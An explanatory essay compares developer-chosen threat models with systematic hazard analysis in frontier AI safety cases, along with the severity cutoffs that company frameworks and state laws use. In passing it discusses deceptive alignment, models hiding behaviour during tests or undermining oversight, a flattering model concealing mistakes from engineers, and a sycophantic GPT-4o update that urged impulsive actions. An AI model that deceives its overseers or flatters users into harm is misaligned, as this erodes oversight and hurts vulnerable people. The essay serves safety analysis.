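# Developer-chosen threat models and systematic hazard analysis in frontier AI assurance

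## Hazard identification and the dispute over frontier AI

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the most capable level available. Developers of these models publish frontier safety frameworks, policies in which each company names the severe risks it tracks and sets out what it will do when a model comes close to them. Since 2024, researchers and some developers have also taken up the safety case, a practice from older industries in which the people responsible for a system argue, with evidence, that it is acceptably safe for a given use in a given environment. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) traces the formal introduction of safety cases to the British nuclear industry in 1965. Carmakers, hospitals and the managers of high-rise buildings have since adopted them.

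Before anyone can write a safety case, someone has to decide which harms it must cover. Safety engineers call this step hazard identification. Frontier developers mostly do this by choosing a few catastrophes, such as a biological attack or a large cyber attack, and reasoning about how a model could contribute to each. Engineers in other dangerous industries more often start from a description of the system and ask the same questions about every part of it. People disagree about whether the developers' method is good enough to support a safety case, and the disagreement is hard to follow without some of the engineers' vocabulary.

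### The order of the work

The usual order of safety work appears in ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), better known as Guide 51, which two international standards bodies wrote for people who draft safety standards. It has five steps:

1. Identify the likely users of the product and anyone else it affects.
2. Identify the intended use, and the misuse that readily predictable human behaviour will lead to.
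3. Identify each hazard, at every stage from installation to disposal.
4. Estimate and evaluate the risk from those hazards.
5. If the risk is not tolerable, reduce it until it is.

The record of this work then goes into a safety case, which is an argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. General risk management has the same sequence under other names. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) calls the stages planning, identification, analysis, evaluation and mitigation.

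ISO/IEC defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, and a hazardous event is an event that can cause harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. For example, a tank of chlorine at a waterworks is a hazard, and a burst valve is a hazardous event. The risk depends on how badly the gas could hurt someone and how likely that is. The likelihood depends on who works near the tank, how often valves burst and whether people can escape in time. Because some risk always remains, safety means freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what counts as tolerable depends on "the current values of society".

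"Loss" comes from a different tradition, system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which traces hazards to unsafe commands and missing feedback among people, software and organisations. In *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, Mylius (2025) defines a loss as an outcome that stakeholders find unacceptable, such as death, injury or major damage. A hazard is a state of the system that will lead to a loss if the conditions around it are at their worst. Under STPA's definition, the hazard is the chlorine tank being above its safe pressure, rather than the tank itself.

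Frontier developers more often speak of threat models. A threat model describes how a particular harm could come about through a model, including who or what causes it, the steps involved, and how the model helps. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) describes threat models as "the specific ways that models might pose threats". Feakins and colleagues think the nearest equivalent in Guide 51 is the hazardous event. The match is loose because a threat model usually involves a series of events.

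The order of the steps matters because each one depends on the one before. At the fourth step, a team estimates the risk from only the hazards it has identified. Suppose it scores each hazard as probability times severity and adds up the scores. A hazard missing from the list adds zero to the total, as if it could never hurt anyone. Nobody designs a test for it or builds a guard against it, and the safety case contains no claim about it for a reviewer to challenge. ISO/IEC include this limit in their definition of "safe", which is protected from "recognized hazards that are likely to cause harm".

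The process is iterative, so a missed hazard can be added later, often after an accident or a near miss. Older industries learned much of what they know this way. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) doubt that frontier AI can rely on it, because some of the possible harms are irreversible or global in scale. Late discovery also makes less severe risks harder to reduce. ISO/IEC recommend changing the design first, then adding guards, and informing the user last. Once a company has finished training a model, changing the design is expensive, while guards and warnings are easier to add.

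### One chat assistant, two starting points

A company's public chat assistant might have six parts: the model, a filter that screens incoming requests, a monitor that checks the answers, a check on who the user is, a team of moderators, and a procedure for handling incidents. Mylius notes that processes like these ordinarily surround a frontier model, and that safety depends on how they interact.

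One analyst begins by asking which catastrophe the assistant could enable, and chooses an attack with a biological weapon, perhaps by a small group with undergraduate training in biology. The analyst divides the project into stages, asks specialists where such a group would normally get stuck, and has them test whether the assistant gets people past that point. If it does, the company trains the model to refuse the relevant requests and sets the filter to catch them. This produces a detailed account of one catastrophe and safeguards designed for it.

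A second analyst begins with the system's parts rather than a catastrophe, asking what each part does and how that could go wrong. The filter meant to stop dangerous requests might let one through, which leads back to the biological weapon. It might also block too much, so that someone describing an overdose gets a refusal when they need an emergency number. The identity check might pass a twelve-year-old as an adult. The monitor might flag a conversation on Friday night and send the alert to a queue that nobody reads until Monday. Engineers might replace the model and leave the monitor tuned to the old one. A couple of these failures could still end in catastrophe.

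Each analyst is likely to miss things that the other finds. The second is likely to miss where amateur weapon-makers get stuck, because that depends on biology and people and does not appear in a diagram of the assistant. The first will think of the unread queue only by luck or experience, because the first procedure does not require checking the moderators' weekend rota. The second procedure also takes more attention. Asking three questions about each of six parts (does it fail to act, does it act when it should not, does it act too late?) produces eighteen prompts before anyone considers how the parts combine, and many of the answers will be trivial.

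### What the two sides claim

Feakins, Habli and Morgan, who work on safety assurance at the University of York, argue that frontier AI has adopted the term "safety case" without most of the engineering that made safety cases valuable. Two 2024 papers, one by Clymer and colleagues and one by Buhl and colleagues, did much to bring safety cases to frontier AI. Both recommended them partly because nuclear power, aviation and similar industries already use them. That is a good reason only if frontier AI also adopts those industries' techniques. Feakins and colleagues conclude that if it adopts none of them, the reason no longer holds, and researchers who present evidence at the moment of release should call it something other than a safety case.

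Their main complaint is that AI safety cases lack a risk assessment. In safety engineering, engineers develop the case alongside the system, from the start of development to decommissioning, and record what they did about each hazard. The AI versions mostly start from a finished model, and their argument is that tests have found nothing bad enough to stop its release. They compare this with aircraft, which are safe to fly because of decisions engineers made throughout development, with tests such as those for bird strikes as only one step. Without that history, a safety case can become what the field calls "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision. They also report smaller errors. One published AI safety argument rests a claim directly on evidence without explaining why the evidence supports it. Another paper recommends reviewing "risk cases" alongside safety cases, although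 the UK Ministry of Defence had considered and rejected them.

The York paper's complaint about timing is well supported, since Clymer and colleagues wrote that they "specifically focus on deployment decisions". The paper is weaker on hazard identification. Its worked example argues that a frontier system will not lead to catastrophic impact because two hazardous events are controlled: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities, and deceptive alignment, in which a model appears to share its developers' aims while pursuing others. Both were taken from the existing AI literature rather than derived from a description of a system, which is the practice the paper wants frontier AI to learn from. The paper also grants that many quantitative methods from safety assurance may not work well for systems this uncertain, and that the AI researchers' tests could form an important part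 of a proper evaluation.

Mylius looked more closely at how developers identify hazards. In the frameworks then available from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI, and in two surveys of industry practice, Mylius found references to "workshops and exercises with experts, internal discussions and expert forecasting" but no description of a systematic method. Workshops may well find the right hazards, but Mylius argues that this is hard to verify because reviewers have no set of questions to go back through to look for gaps. Mylius concludes that without a systematic method, high assurance that no significant risk has escaped notice is impossible. This conclusion is based on how the methods work rather than on a count of hazards that developers missed.

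Those frameworks date from 2024 and early 2025, and later evidence mostly supports the finding. In December 2025 Stelling and colleagues, writing for SaferAI, scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median score for risk identification was 16%, and the best, OpenAI's, was 32%. No company scored above 10% for committing to a process that would find new kinds of risk, and only Meta and xAI published concrete threat scenarios. Their question differs slightly from Mylius's, since a company could analyse biological risk methodically and still have no process for discovering other kinds of risk. They also scored documents rather than practice, so a company with careful internal practices but little published detail would do badly.

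Ziosi and colleagues found a similar imbalance in April 2026. Standards describe several structured methods for finding sources of risk, including HAZOP, in which a team searches for deviations from a design's intent, and FMEA, which examines how each part can fail. But many of the companies' frameworks focus on what a model can do and how it tends to behave, and cover less systematically how people access it and what they connect it to.

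The two newest texts refer more freely to structured processes. In its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI claims to have "a variety of structured processes" for identifying risks. The section on identification lists sources of advice, including the company's own research, academics, industry bodies and governments, but names none of the processes. When it released the document on 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework was still the foundation for managing the most serious risks. That framework has its own "structured risk assessment process", which the company described in *Updating our Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. OpenAI prioritizes a capability if the risk from it is plausible, measurable, severe, net new, and either instantaneous or irremediable. Such criteria help sort capabilities that somebody has already proposed, but they do not generate new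 candidates.

The July 2026 version of Anthropic's policy has the same gap. The company commits to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months that gives its criteria for deciding which threat models to assess, but the policy does not prescribe a method for identifying the candidates. In-house specialists carry out the assessment and draft the report, usually with comments from trusted outsiders. Mylius's finding therefore still held in mid-2026 for these two companies' published policies, at least in the parts that describe how they identify risks. The companies may use something more systematic in private.

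Developers answer that the narrow focus is deliberate. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current policy concentrates on "a small number of particularly salient catastrophic risks". Anthropic adds that other harms matter too, and that it handles them through its usage policy and its research on societal impacts. OpenAI prepares in advance only for severe harms that come too fast, or last too long, to remedy afterwards.

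Mylius accepts part of this, writing that where threat modelling has already identified hazards of particular concern, safety work should focus on preventing those hazards rather than on covering everything. The critics doubt that threat modelling has identified those hazards yet.

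## Defining the system and its context of use

Engineers who build dangerous machines describe the machine and its surroundings before they look for hazards. Feakins and colleagues hold that safety management always begins this way. *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) sets out the steps for an aircraft autopilot. The engineers first describe the environment, which includes the airframe, the weather, the pilots, and the sensors and how often they fail. They then state what the autopilot must do in that environment, such as keep the aircraft within some range of altitude. Finally, they look for hazards in how the autopilot and its environment interact. The environment matters because an autopilot that pitches the nose down without a command is a hazard in flight but only a nuisance on a test bench.

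Bloomfield and Rushby, who specialise in critical software, think most failures begin in these early steps. They trace aircraft accidents to safety requirements that did not deal with every hazard, and report that none in modern aircraft were caused by a failure to verify that a system met its specification. Gaps in the requirements can result from a poor description of the environment. In the fatal Boeing 737 crashes involving the MCAS flight-control software, nobody had dealt properly with a fault in a single sensor.

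The same machine can pose different hazards in different places. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) gives the example of a humanoid robot. In a care home it works close to frail people who may move unpredictably, so engineers limit the force it can apply. In a factory the people at risk are mostly maintenance staff, and the most important control may be a way to switch off the robot's autonomy before they approach.

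### The case that a general-purpose model has no context

A frontier developer can object that a general-purpose model has no stated use and no known environment. In its strongest form, the argument is that hazard methods look for departures from what the designers intended, and nobody can say what counts as a departure for a system meant to do almost anything. Listing the uses does not help, because the list has no end and an attacker will choose a use that is not on it. Developers must also prepare for models that nobody has built yet, which have no design to analyse. There are fewer catastrophes than uses, and a model that can help make a biological weapon is dangerous in any product. On this argument, the analyst should therefore start from the catastrophe and work back to the model, which is threat modelling.

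Parts of this argument appear in several sources. *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) comes from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members were then Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. It contrasts frontier AI with industries such as nuclear power, "which have a clearly defined use case". Because the companies' frameworks look ahead to more capable systems, they "rely more heavily on methodologies like threat modeling and expert consultation". The Forum adds that AI developers worry more about deliberate misuse than the aviation industry does, and that they lack the long records of component failure that nuclear engineers use to estimate risk.

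Buhl, Sett and colleagues (2024) write in *Safety cases for frontier AI* that assessing every risk scenario individually is "virtually impossible" when people can use a system for anything. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* acknowledges a similar limit for misuse and unexpected behaviour, and recommends threat modelling as a structured way to find and rank risks early.

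None of them says that threat modelling is the only feasible method. The Forum makes a comparative claim, and Microsoft says the method helps teams prepare. Buhl and colleagues conclude instead that developers may have to write safety cases for particular applications rather than for general release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also names two prominent ways of identifying risks from general-purpose AI, threat modelling and risk taxonomies. The claim that threat modelling is the only feasible method therefore has little support, but the rest of the argument has a good deal, some of it from safety engineers.

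Bloomfield and Rushby accept that the environment of a foundation model, a general model on which other people build applications, is typically unknown. This makes the first five of their eight steps difficult, from describing the environment to checking that the safety requirements cover every hazard. They think application developers must do that work. McDermid and colleagues observe that the idea of deviation works for conventional systems because their scope is narrow, and that applying it to general-purpose AI would need more research. They also think traditional safety analysis, which is done largely by hand, is intractable at the scale and pace of general-purpose AI.

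### What a developer can describe

The public mostly uses a product rather than a bare model, and the developer knows a lot about that product. Buhl and colleagues sketch what a specification might contain. It describes the model's size and training, who can use it (anyone with a free online account), and how an AI assistant flags breaches of the usage policy to a member of staff. In their sketch, the safety case remains valid within a margin that allows for a year's improvement in prompting and scaffolding (the software that helps a model carry out tasks), and for some further training. Once the model passes that margin, the developer has to write a new case.

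Buhl and colleagues treat open-ended use by many people as a legitimate operating context, whose key elements are who can use the model and in what ways. A developer can therefore specify the context without predicting what users will ask or naming particular tasks.

Bloomfield and Rushby warn that complex systems fail when engineers draw the system boundary around the equipment, or in AI around the algorithm, and leave out the people and organisations that deliver the service. They would also include members of the public who use the system in ways its designers never planned, and the infrastructure that distributes updates. Their example is the CrowdStrike crash, in which a faulty security update disabled computers around the world.

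Ziosi and colleagues list the system boundary as an open problem. Standards require an organisation to identify its role, such as producer, provider or customer, but one AI company may be both producer and provider, and a customer who fine-tunes a model becomes something like a producer. They found no standard way to list what an AI system depends on or who is responsible where two companies' components meet. Suppose an airline puts the chat assistant from the previous section on its booking site. When the assistant's monitor flags a conversation, the airline and the assistant's supplier may each believe that the other reads the alerts. An analysis that covers only one company's part of the system will miss this.

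Even a complete product description leaves part of the context of use undefined. Bloomfield and Rushby divide any system into a mechanism and an environment, and locate the hazards in the environment. The filters, monitors and moderators all belong to the mechanism. A developer could describe them all, and find flaws such as alerts going unread at weekends, but still know little about what users with free accounts will do.

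One remedy is to restrict the environment rather than predict it. Engineers of self-driving cars declare an operational design domain, which specifies the road layouts, speed limits and weather in which the car may drive itself. Nuclear engineers set limits on pressure, temperature and flow, and a separate protection system enforces them without needing a detailed model of the core. An AI company could similarly confine an assistant to certain customers, tools or subjects. It would have to enforce these limits, though, and each one would reduce the generality that the company is selling. Limits on tools look easier to enforce than limits on subjects, because software can block a connection to a laboratory robot more reliably than it can detect every question about chemistry.

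### The carmakers' assumed context

Suppliers of car parts face a smaller version of the same problem, since they may design a part before knowing which car it will go into. ISO 26262, the safety standard for electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles, lets them develop the part as a "safety element out of context". The supplier writes down an assumed use and analyses the part against it. The carmaker must later check that the assumptions hold in the real car and deal with any that do not.

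A model developer could do something similar. It might assume that a qualified person reads every output before anyone acts on it, that the model cannot operate equipment, and that customers leave the developer's request filter on. It would analyse the hazards under those assumptions and publish the assumptions with the results. A hospital that wanted the model to draft discharge letters would then check each assumption against its own practice. If its doctors sign the letters without reading them, the first assumption is false, and the hospital has to deal with the wrong doses that the developer had expected a doctor to catch.

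McDermid and colleagues think the tests that developers already run on models resemble this approach, because both examine a component apart from its eventual use. The resemblance is only partial, since the hospital cannot work out from a test score alone which conditions to check. The developer also has to write those conditions down.

They doubt that the approach works well even for cars. One of them advised on a flat electric motor for electric vehicles. A manufacturer could fit one at each wheel, one on the rear axle and one at each front wheel, or one or two to drive only the rear wheels. Analysing all these arrangements was more complex than analysing an actual design. A language model has far more possible arrangements than the motor had.

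Other problems are probably worse than variety. A carmaker does not usually rebuild the motor, but customers fine-tune models, so the model in use may no longer be the one the developer analysed. Someone who uses a chat assistant directly has no engineer to check the developer's assumptions, and an attacker would try to violate those assumptions. Engineers also understand how motors fail much better than how trained models fail. The approach looks most useful when a developer sells to a hospital, bank or airline with its own safety staff, but it offers little protection when a company releases a model to everyone.

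### Upstream models and downstream systems

McDermid and colleagues call work on the model alone "upstream" safety and work on a system in its context of use "downstream" safety. They would like upstream tests to produce a list of the general ways in which models go wrong, for downstream engineers to use. One entry might be distributional shift, in which the conditions of use differ from the training data. A team building a self-driving car would then ask whether French and German road signs differ enough to send the car onto an unsafe path. McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that the proposal is speculative, and nobody has yet worked out how to turn such entries into the specific prompts that hazard analysis needs.

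*The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) combines the two kinds of work in one structure. BIG stands for balanced, integrated and grounded. The top-level argument is that using the system is ethically acceptable, including who gets the benefits and who bears the risks. The next level argues that the whole system is safe, both within its defined operating context and when it leaves that context. Arguments about the AI models sit below this, and each requirement on a model should trace back to a hazard in the system. A general-purpose model has a separate branch covering dangerous capabilities and the safeguards against them.

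A developer who knows how a system will be used can find hazards they would otherwise have no reason to look for. For example, researchers trained a system to recommend treatment for sepsis, including doses of vasopressors, drugs that raise blood pressure. Intensive care clinicians know that a sudden change of dose can cause dangerously low or high blood pressure or a disturbed heart rhythm, so the researchers checked how often the system recommended one. In 2,160 cases, it recommended a large change 35% of the time, while clinicians had made one 3% of the time. The researchers then altered the training to penalise sudden changes, and the system's rate fell to 8%.

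The sepsis system, however, had a single purpose, as did most of the paper's other examples. For general-purpose models, Habli and colleagues adapt a capability-based argument from Clymer and colleagues. They also say that case studies of real AI systems are urgently needed. The York papers led by Feakins, McDermid and Habli are not independent of one another, since Habli is an author of all three. Together they make a good case for analysing applications in context, but they do not show that anyone can do this for a product with no particular application.

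### Learning the uses from the users

A company with a public product has a record of how people use it. The Frontier Model Forum reports that some developers look for risks outside their current lists by studying how people use deployed models. Buhl and colleagues want developers to keep updating a safety case after release, because people may use the system in unexpected ways. The practice does not seem to have become systematic, as Ziosi and colleagues judge that methods for anticipating misuse are immature and that most organisations do not systematically list misuse scenarios.

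Observing work in practice can reveal hazards that an official description hides. Habli and colleagues describe research on how intensive-care staff give drugs through a drip. The written procedure suggests that nurses should always have a prescription first. In an emergency, though, a doctor may tell a nurse to give the drug immediately, and the doctor then writes the prescription afterwards. An AI tool that required an electronic prescription first would follow the procedure but could delay urgent treatment.

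How much a sample reveals depends on how common the use is. If a company reviews a million randomly chosen conversations, a use that occurs once in every 10,000 will turn up about a hundred times, but a misuse that occurs once in ten million has only about a 10% chance of turning up. Targeted searches do better, but somebody has to think of what to search for. The logs also come from the current model, and the next one may attract new uses because it can do more. If the company has published the model's weights, people can run it on their own computers, and the company may have no logs of what they do.

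Sampling therefore reveals everyday hazards more reliably than rare attacks. Everyday hazards still matter because, as Bloomfield and Rushby point out, a minor risk may become intolerable when AI repeats it on a vast scale. They urge companies and governments to analyse representative applications as well as the worst cases. A company could start with the twenty most common uses, even without a complete list.

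### The context inside a threat model

Every threat model includes a context of use. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes threat modelling for misuse as partly asking what a given threat actor could do with the available capabilities. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) organises its analysis of severe risks by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability.

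Thresholds that mention only a capability rest on the same assumptions. Habli and colleagues examine a Google DeepMind threshold for a model that could significantly help a non-expert develop known biological threats. Harm would follow only if a non-expert wanted to cause it, had access to the model, and had the resources to act on its answers. They conclude that a general-purpose model cannot produce harm on its own.

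This weakens the claim that no context is available, since developers write one down whenever they model a threat. It also changes what they have to justify. Bloomfield and Rushby consider it plausible to look at worst cases when the real applications are unknown, but they object that the safety commitments AI companies made at the 2024 Seoul summit did not explain how those particular applications, hazards and environments were selected.

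Nuclear engineers cannot list every event that might strike a reactor, so they select extreme ones, such as the largest credible tsunami or the heaviest object that might crash into the building, and design the plant to withstand them. These "design basis events" work because a wall that stops the largest wave will also stop smaller ones. Bloomfield and Rushby think it may be difficult to find a set with adequate coverage for AI, where events vary in many more ways. Designing for the worst case covers milder versions of the same harm but not other kinds of harm, so a safeguard that stops a model from helping with a biological weapon does not stop it from giving bad advice on medication.

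### Bare models, products and internal use

The defence is strongest for a bare model, especially one that a company is still planning or is about to release for anyone to download. Habli and colleagues agree that some capabilities, such as hiding behaviour during tests or undermining human oversight, are worrying in any setting. They want developers to show with high confidence that a model does not do these things, and to assess the safety risk as soon as they know where the model will operate.

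Starting from a few far-reaching harms is a normal part of safety engineering. Aircraft engineers, for example, separately analyse "particular risks", which are single events that affect many systems. If an engine bursts, the fragments can sever power, hydraulic and fuel lines at once. McDermid and colleagues suggest that the dangerous capabilities in frontier frameworks are best understood as risks of this kind. However, aircraft engineers analyse particular risks in addition to the aircraft's functions.

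For a product, the defence justifies threat modelling, but the developer must still do the rest of the work. Bloomfield and Rushby leave the early steps of hazard analysis to application developers because a foundation model's maker cannot see the application. A company that runs its own chat assistant is the application developer, so it must do those steps itself. It can describe the mechanism, study the common uses, and keep threat modelling for the rare and deliberate attacks that the first two methods would probably miss.

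The defence is weakest when a company uses a model internally. Mylius analysed a hypothetical AI company in which a model runs research experiments, with access to the company's code and a web browser. The system boundary enclosed the whole company, including the staff who use the model, the teams that attack and defend it, two AI monitors, a human auditor and the file store. The internet was outside the boundary. A real company would have more parts, but it chooses the users, grants the permissions and can inspect the logs. Mylius cites a proposal by Khlaaf (2023) to use STPA on the interactions between the parts of such complex systems. The company may still not know what the model will try to do, but it can specify exactly where the model is and what it can access.

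## Setting a severity cutoff

Once a developer has described its system, it has to decide how severe a harm must be to include in its analysis. Some frontier frameworks and state laws cover only harms above a threshold, usually a number of casualties or a sum of money. Developers and legislators apply this severity cutoff early, so they can exclude a harm below it before anyone estimates how likely it is.

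### The numbers in current texts

A footnote in OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines "severe harm" as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) sets a far lower threshold. Its text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident.

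The amendment to New York's RAISE Act published by the New York State Senate uses the same figures. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a note by the law firm Wiley. *Trust but Verify* (2026), by Scott Singer and colleagues at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, credits SB 53 with inspiring a similar framework in Illinois as well. An older definition comes from the 2024 paper by Clymer and colleagues that helped bring safety cases to frontier AI. Feakins and colleagues quote it as "billions of dollars in damages or thousands of deaths".

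| Text | People | Money | One event or a running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clymer and colleagues, 2024 | Thousands of deaths | Billions of dollars in damages | Not specified |
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework, April 2025 | Death or grave injury of thousands | Hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage | Not specified |
| California SB 53, September 2025 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident |
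| New York RAISE Act, in force January 2027 | Death or serious injury of more than 50 | More than $1 billion in property damage or loss | One incident |
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | More than 50 deaths | $1 billion in property damage or losses | One incident |

Under SB 53, a company must publish a framework if it has more than $500 million in yearly revenue and trains a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers such as Anthropic, Google and Meta therefore have to work with California's figures, even if their own policies use different ones.

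The cutoffs do not seem to come from a common scale. Dividing the dollar damage by the number of casualties gives about $20 million per casualty in California, about $100 million in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, and $1 million in the definition from 2024. California's cutoff also changed during drafting, and a committee analysis from the California State Assembly described an earlier version as covering risks of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage.

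Size alone does not bring a harm under SB 53. The model must also have done one of three things:

- given expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carried out a cyber attack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evaded the control of its developer or user.

The Act excludes information available elsewhere in much the same form. If a model repeatedly gave a hospital the same wrong medical advice and 60 patients died, the case would meet the Act's casualty threshold but probably fall outside its list of covered incidents. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the catastrophic risks the law covers with more immediate ones such as bias, misinformation and loss of privacy.

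OpenAI now uses the phrase "severe harm" in two documents with different cutoffs. It wrote the Frontier Governance Framework to meet its legal obligations, and acknowledges there that the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently. An attack that killed 200 people would count as severe under the Frontier Governance Framework but fall well short of the Preparedness Framework's cutoff. The Frontier Governance Framework mentions only fatalities, whereas California also counts serious injuries, but OpenAI presents its fatality figure as an example of what the definition includes rather than as a limit.

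A lower severity cutoff does not necessarily bring in safeguards for weaker models. In biology and cyber security, the upper two tiers of capability in the Governance Framework repeat the High and Critical thresholds of the Preparedness Framework almost word for word. The same threshold may suit both cutoffs, because a model that helps a novice make a known pathogen could contribute to sixty deaths or six thousand. If so, the cutoff matters mostly earlier, when a company decides which kinds of harm to track at all.

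OpenAI may not keep its higher figure. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company was revising its Preparedness Framework because the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* shows that the company was still applying the existing framework to its Astra model on 1 September.

### Ten thousand injuries and one catastrophe

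A severity cutoff can leave out harm that is large in total but spread across many incidents. Suppose a billion people use a chat assistant, and each year it contributes to a serious injury for one in every 100,000 of them. One person takes the wrong dose of a medicine, and another puts off seeing a doctor about chest pain. These 10,000 serious injuries a year would not meet the California definition, because each happens to one person in a separate conversation, far short of 50 people in a single incident.

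The answer might change if injuries are added up over time. Ten thousand grave injuries certainly amount to "thousands of people", but OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not specify whether they must happen together. A reader could argue either way, which is awkward because the definition determines what the company prepares for.

Now suppose the same assistant also carries a 0.1% chance each year of enabling an attack that kills a million people. Multiplying the probability by the number of deaths gives the expected harm:

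0.001 × 1,000,000 = 1,000 expected deaths a year.

If the chance is really 1%, the figure is 10,000.

Comparing the two harms requires a judgement about how many serious injuries are as bad as one death. If the number is ten, the 10,000 injuries are as bad as 1,000 deaths, and the two harms are equal when the attack's probability is 0.1%. The attack is ten times worse than the injuries at 1% and a tenth as bad at 0.01%. The ranking therefore depends on the attack's probability, and nobody has a record of such attacks from which to estimate it.

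The injuries are easier to estimate. If they happen independently, chance alone would move a yearly total of 10,000 by only about 100. It is harder to tell how many the assistant caused, since some people would have taken the wrong dose without it. Still, a company could narrow the range by studying a sample of cases, which it cannot do for an attack that has never happened.

A cutoff avoids this comparison by giving the injuries no weight. That gives the right result only if the attack is likely enough, and is badly wrong otherwise. Ranking by expected harm has its own problem, because an average can hide what people face. Over ten years, there would almost certainly be about 100,000 injuries, while an attack with a 0.1% yearly chance would probably not happen. If it did, it would kill a million people at once, a loss that society could not treat as a lesson for next time.

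Feakins and colleagues also point out that if a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear to be infinite, and the risk would outweigh everything else on the list however small its probability. British safety regulation deals with this problem through the principle of "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). Whoever is responsible for a risk must keep reducing it until the cost of going further would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. ALARP needs no severity cutoff, and it can justify both cheap fixes for modest harms and expensive fixes for terrible ones.

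### Harms that reach users one at a time

The rate of one in 100,000 is invented, and nobody has a reliable count of the injuries that chat assistants cause, but there are estimates of how many people might be exposed. In *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of the people using ChatGPT in a given week had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so the first group included over a million people and the second more than half a million.

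Those numbers mean that a small change in how ChatGPT answers people in crisis reaches a very large group. If its replies made matters worse for one in a thousand of the million or so people in the first group, that would be about a thousand people a week. The numbers do not measure harm caused by ChatGPT, because many of these people would have been in crisis anyway and some may have got useful help.

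In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model more sycophantic, meaning more prone to flatter users and agree with them. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI explained that the update had validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. The company admitted that it had not tested specifically for sycophancy before release, and promised to treat behavioural problems like this as grounds for blocking a launch.

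SB 53 also does not define "single incident", and it is unclear whether this episode would count as one. One update changed the model for everybody, but any harm happened in separate conversations. An engineer tracing causes would probably treat the update as one event with many victims, while a lawyer might see thousands of unrelated events. SB 53 would exclude the case on either reading, because flattery is not one of the three behaviors it lists.

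In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged his plans. Seven more lawsuits over suicides and delusions followed in California that November. OpenAI has denied responsibility in the first case. Lawsuits are poor evidence of how often a harm occurs, because they record allegations and few injured people sue. But they describe how a harm might happen in enough detail for an analyst to add it to a list.

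*Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) cites a finding by Qiu and colleagues that mental state deteriorated in more than 34.4% of participants who regularly talked with character-based chatbots. The participants were simulated users, so although the result suggests that such conversations can go badly, it cannot support an estimate of how many real users they hurt.

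### When a wrong goal becomes a hazard

Feakins and colleagues object to cutoffs on more basic grounds. Goal misspecification, in which a system pursues a different goal from the one its designers wanted, is a well-established hazard. They ask who gets to decide when it becomes a hazardous event, and whether that happens only once it causes billions of dollars of damage, once someone could foresee a certain number of deaths, or once the system is superintelligent and scheming.

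The objection rests on ISO/IEC's sequence, in which a team identifies hazards, then considers their severity, and then decides what is tolerable. A team that applies a severity cutoff while identifying hazards decides what is tolerable before it has gathered the evidence for that decision.

A severity cutoff also separates mild and severe results of the same cause. A model trained to win users' approval may learn to flatter them. A more capable model with the same fault might conceal a mistake from the engineers who oversee it, because admitting mistakes loses approval. If a company leaves flattery off the list because it hasn't caused mass deaths, the company loses an early and fairly easy way to learn about concealment.

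A developer could reply that it never denied that misspecified goals are a hazard, and only chose to handle the small consequences elsewhere. That is a fair answer if the other process exists and reports its findings. It is less convincing when a safeguard against a large harm makes a small one worse. In an example from Feakins and colleagues, a company trains a model on human ratings to refuse to help with weapons, and accepts that this training may make the model more sycophantic. The company may well be right to accept that. But if sycophancy falls below the cutoff, the safety case will record the benefit of the training without mentioning this possible side effect.

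Part of the disagreement is about what "safety" means. Fearnley and Habli, also at York, borrow the psychologist Nick Haslam's idea of concept creep, the gradual widening of words about harm, such as "bullying" and "trauma". Vertical creep extends a word to milder cases, and horizontal creep extends it to new kinds of case. They start from the usual engineering meaning of safety, which concerns harm to health, property or the environment. They argue that in AI the word has since moved vertically, to cover general mental wellbeing, and horizontally, to cover systemic injustice and human extinction.

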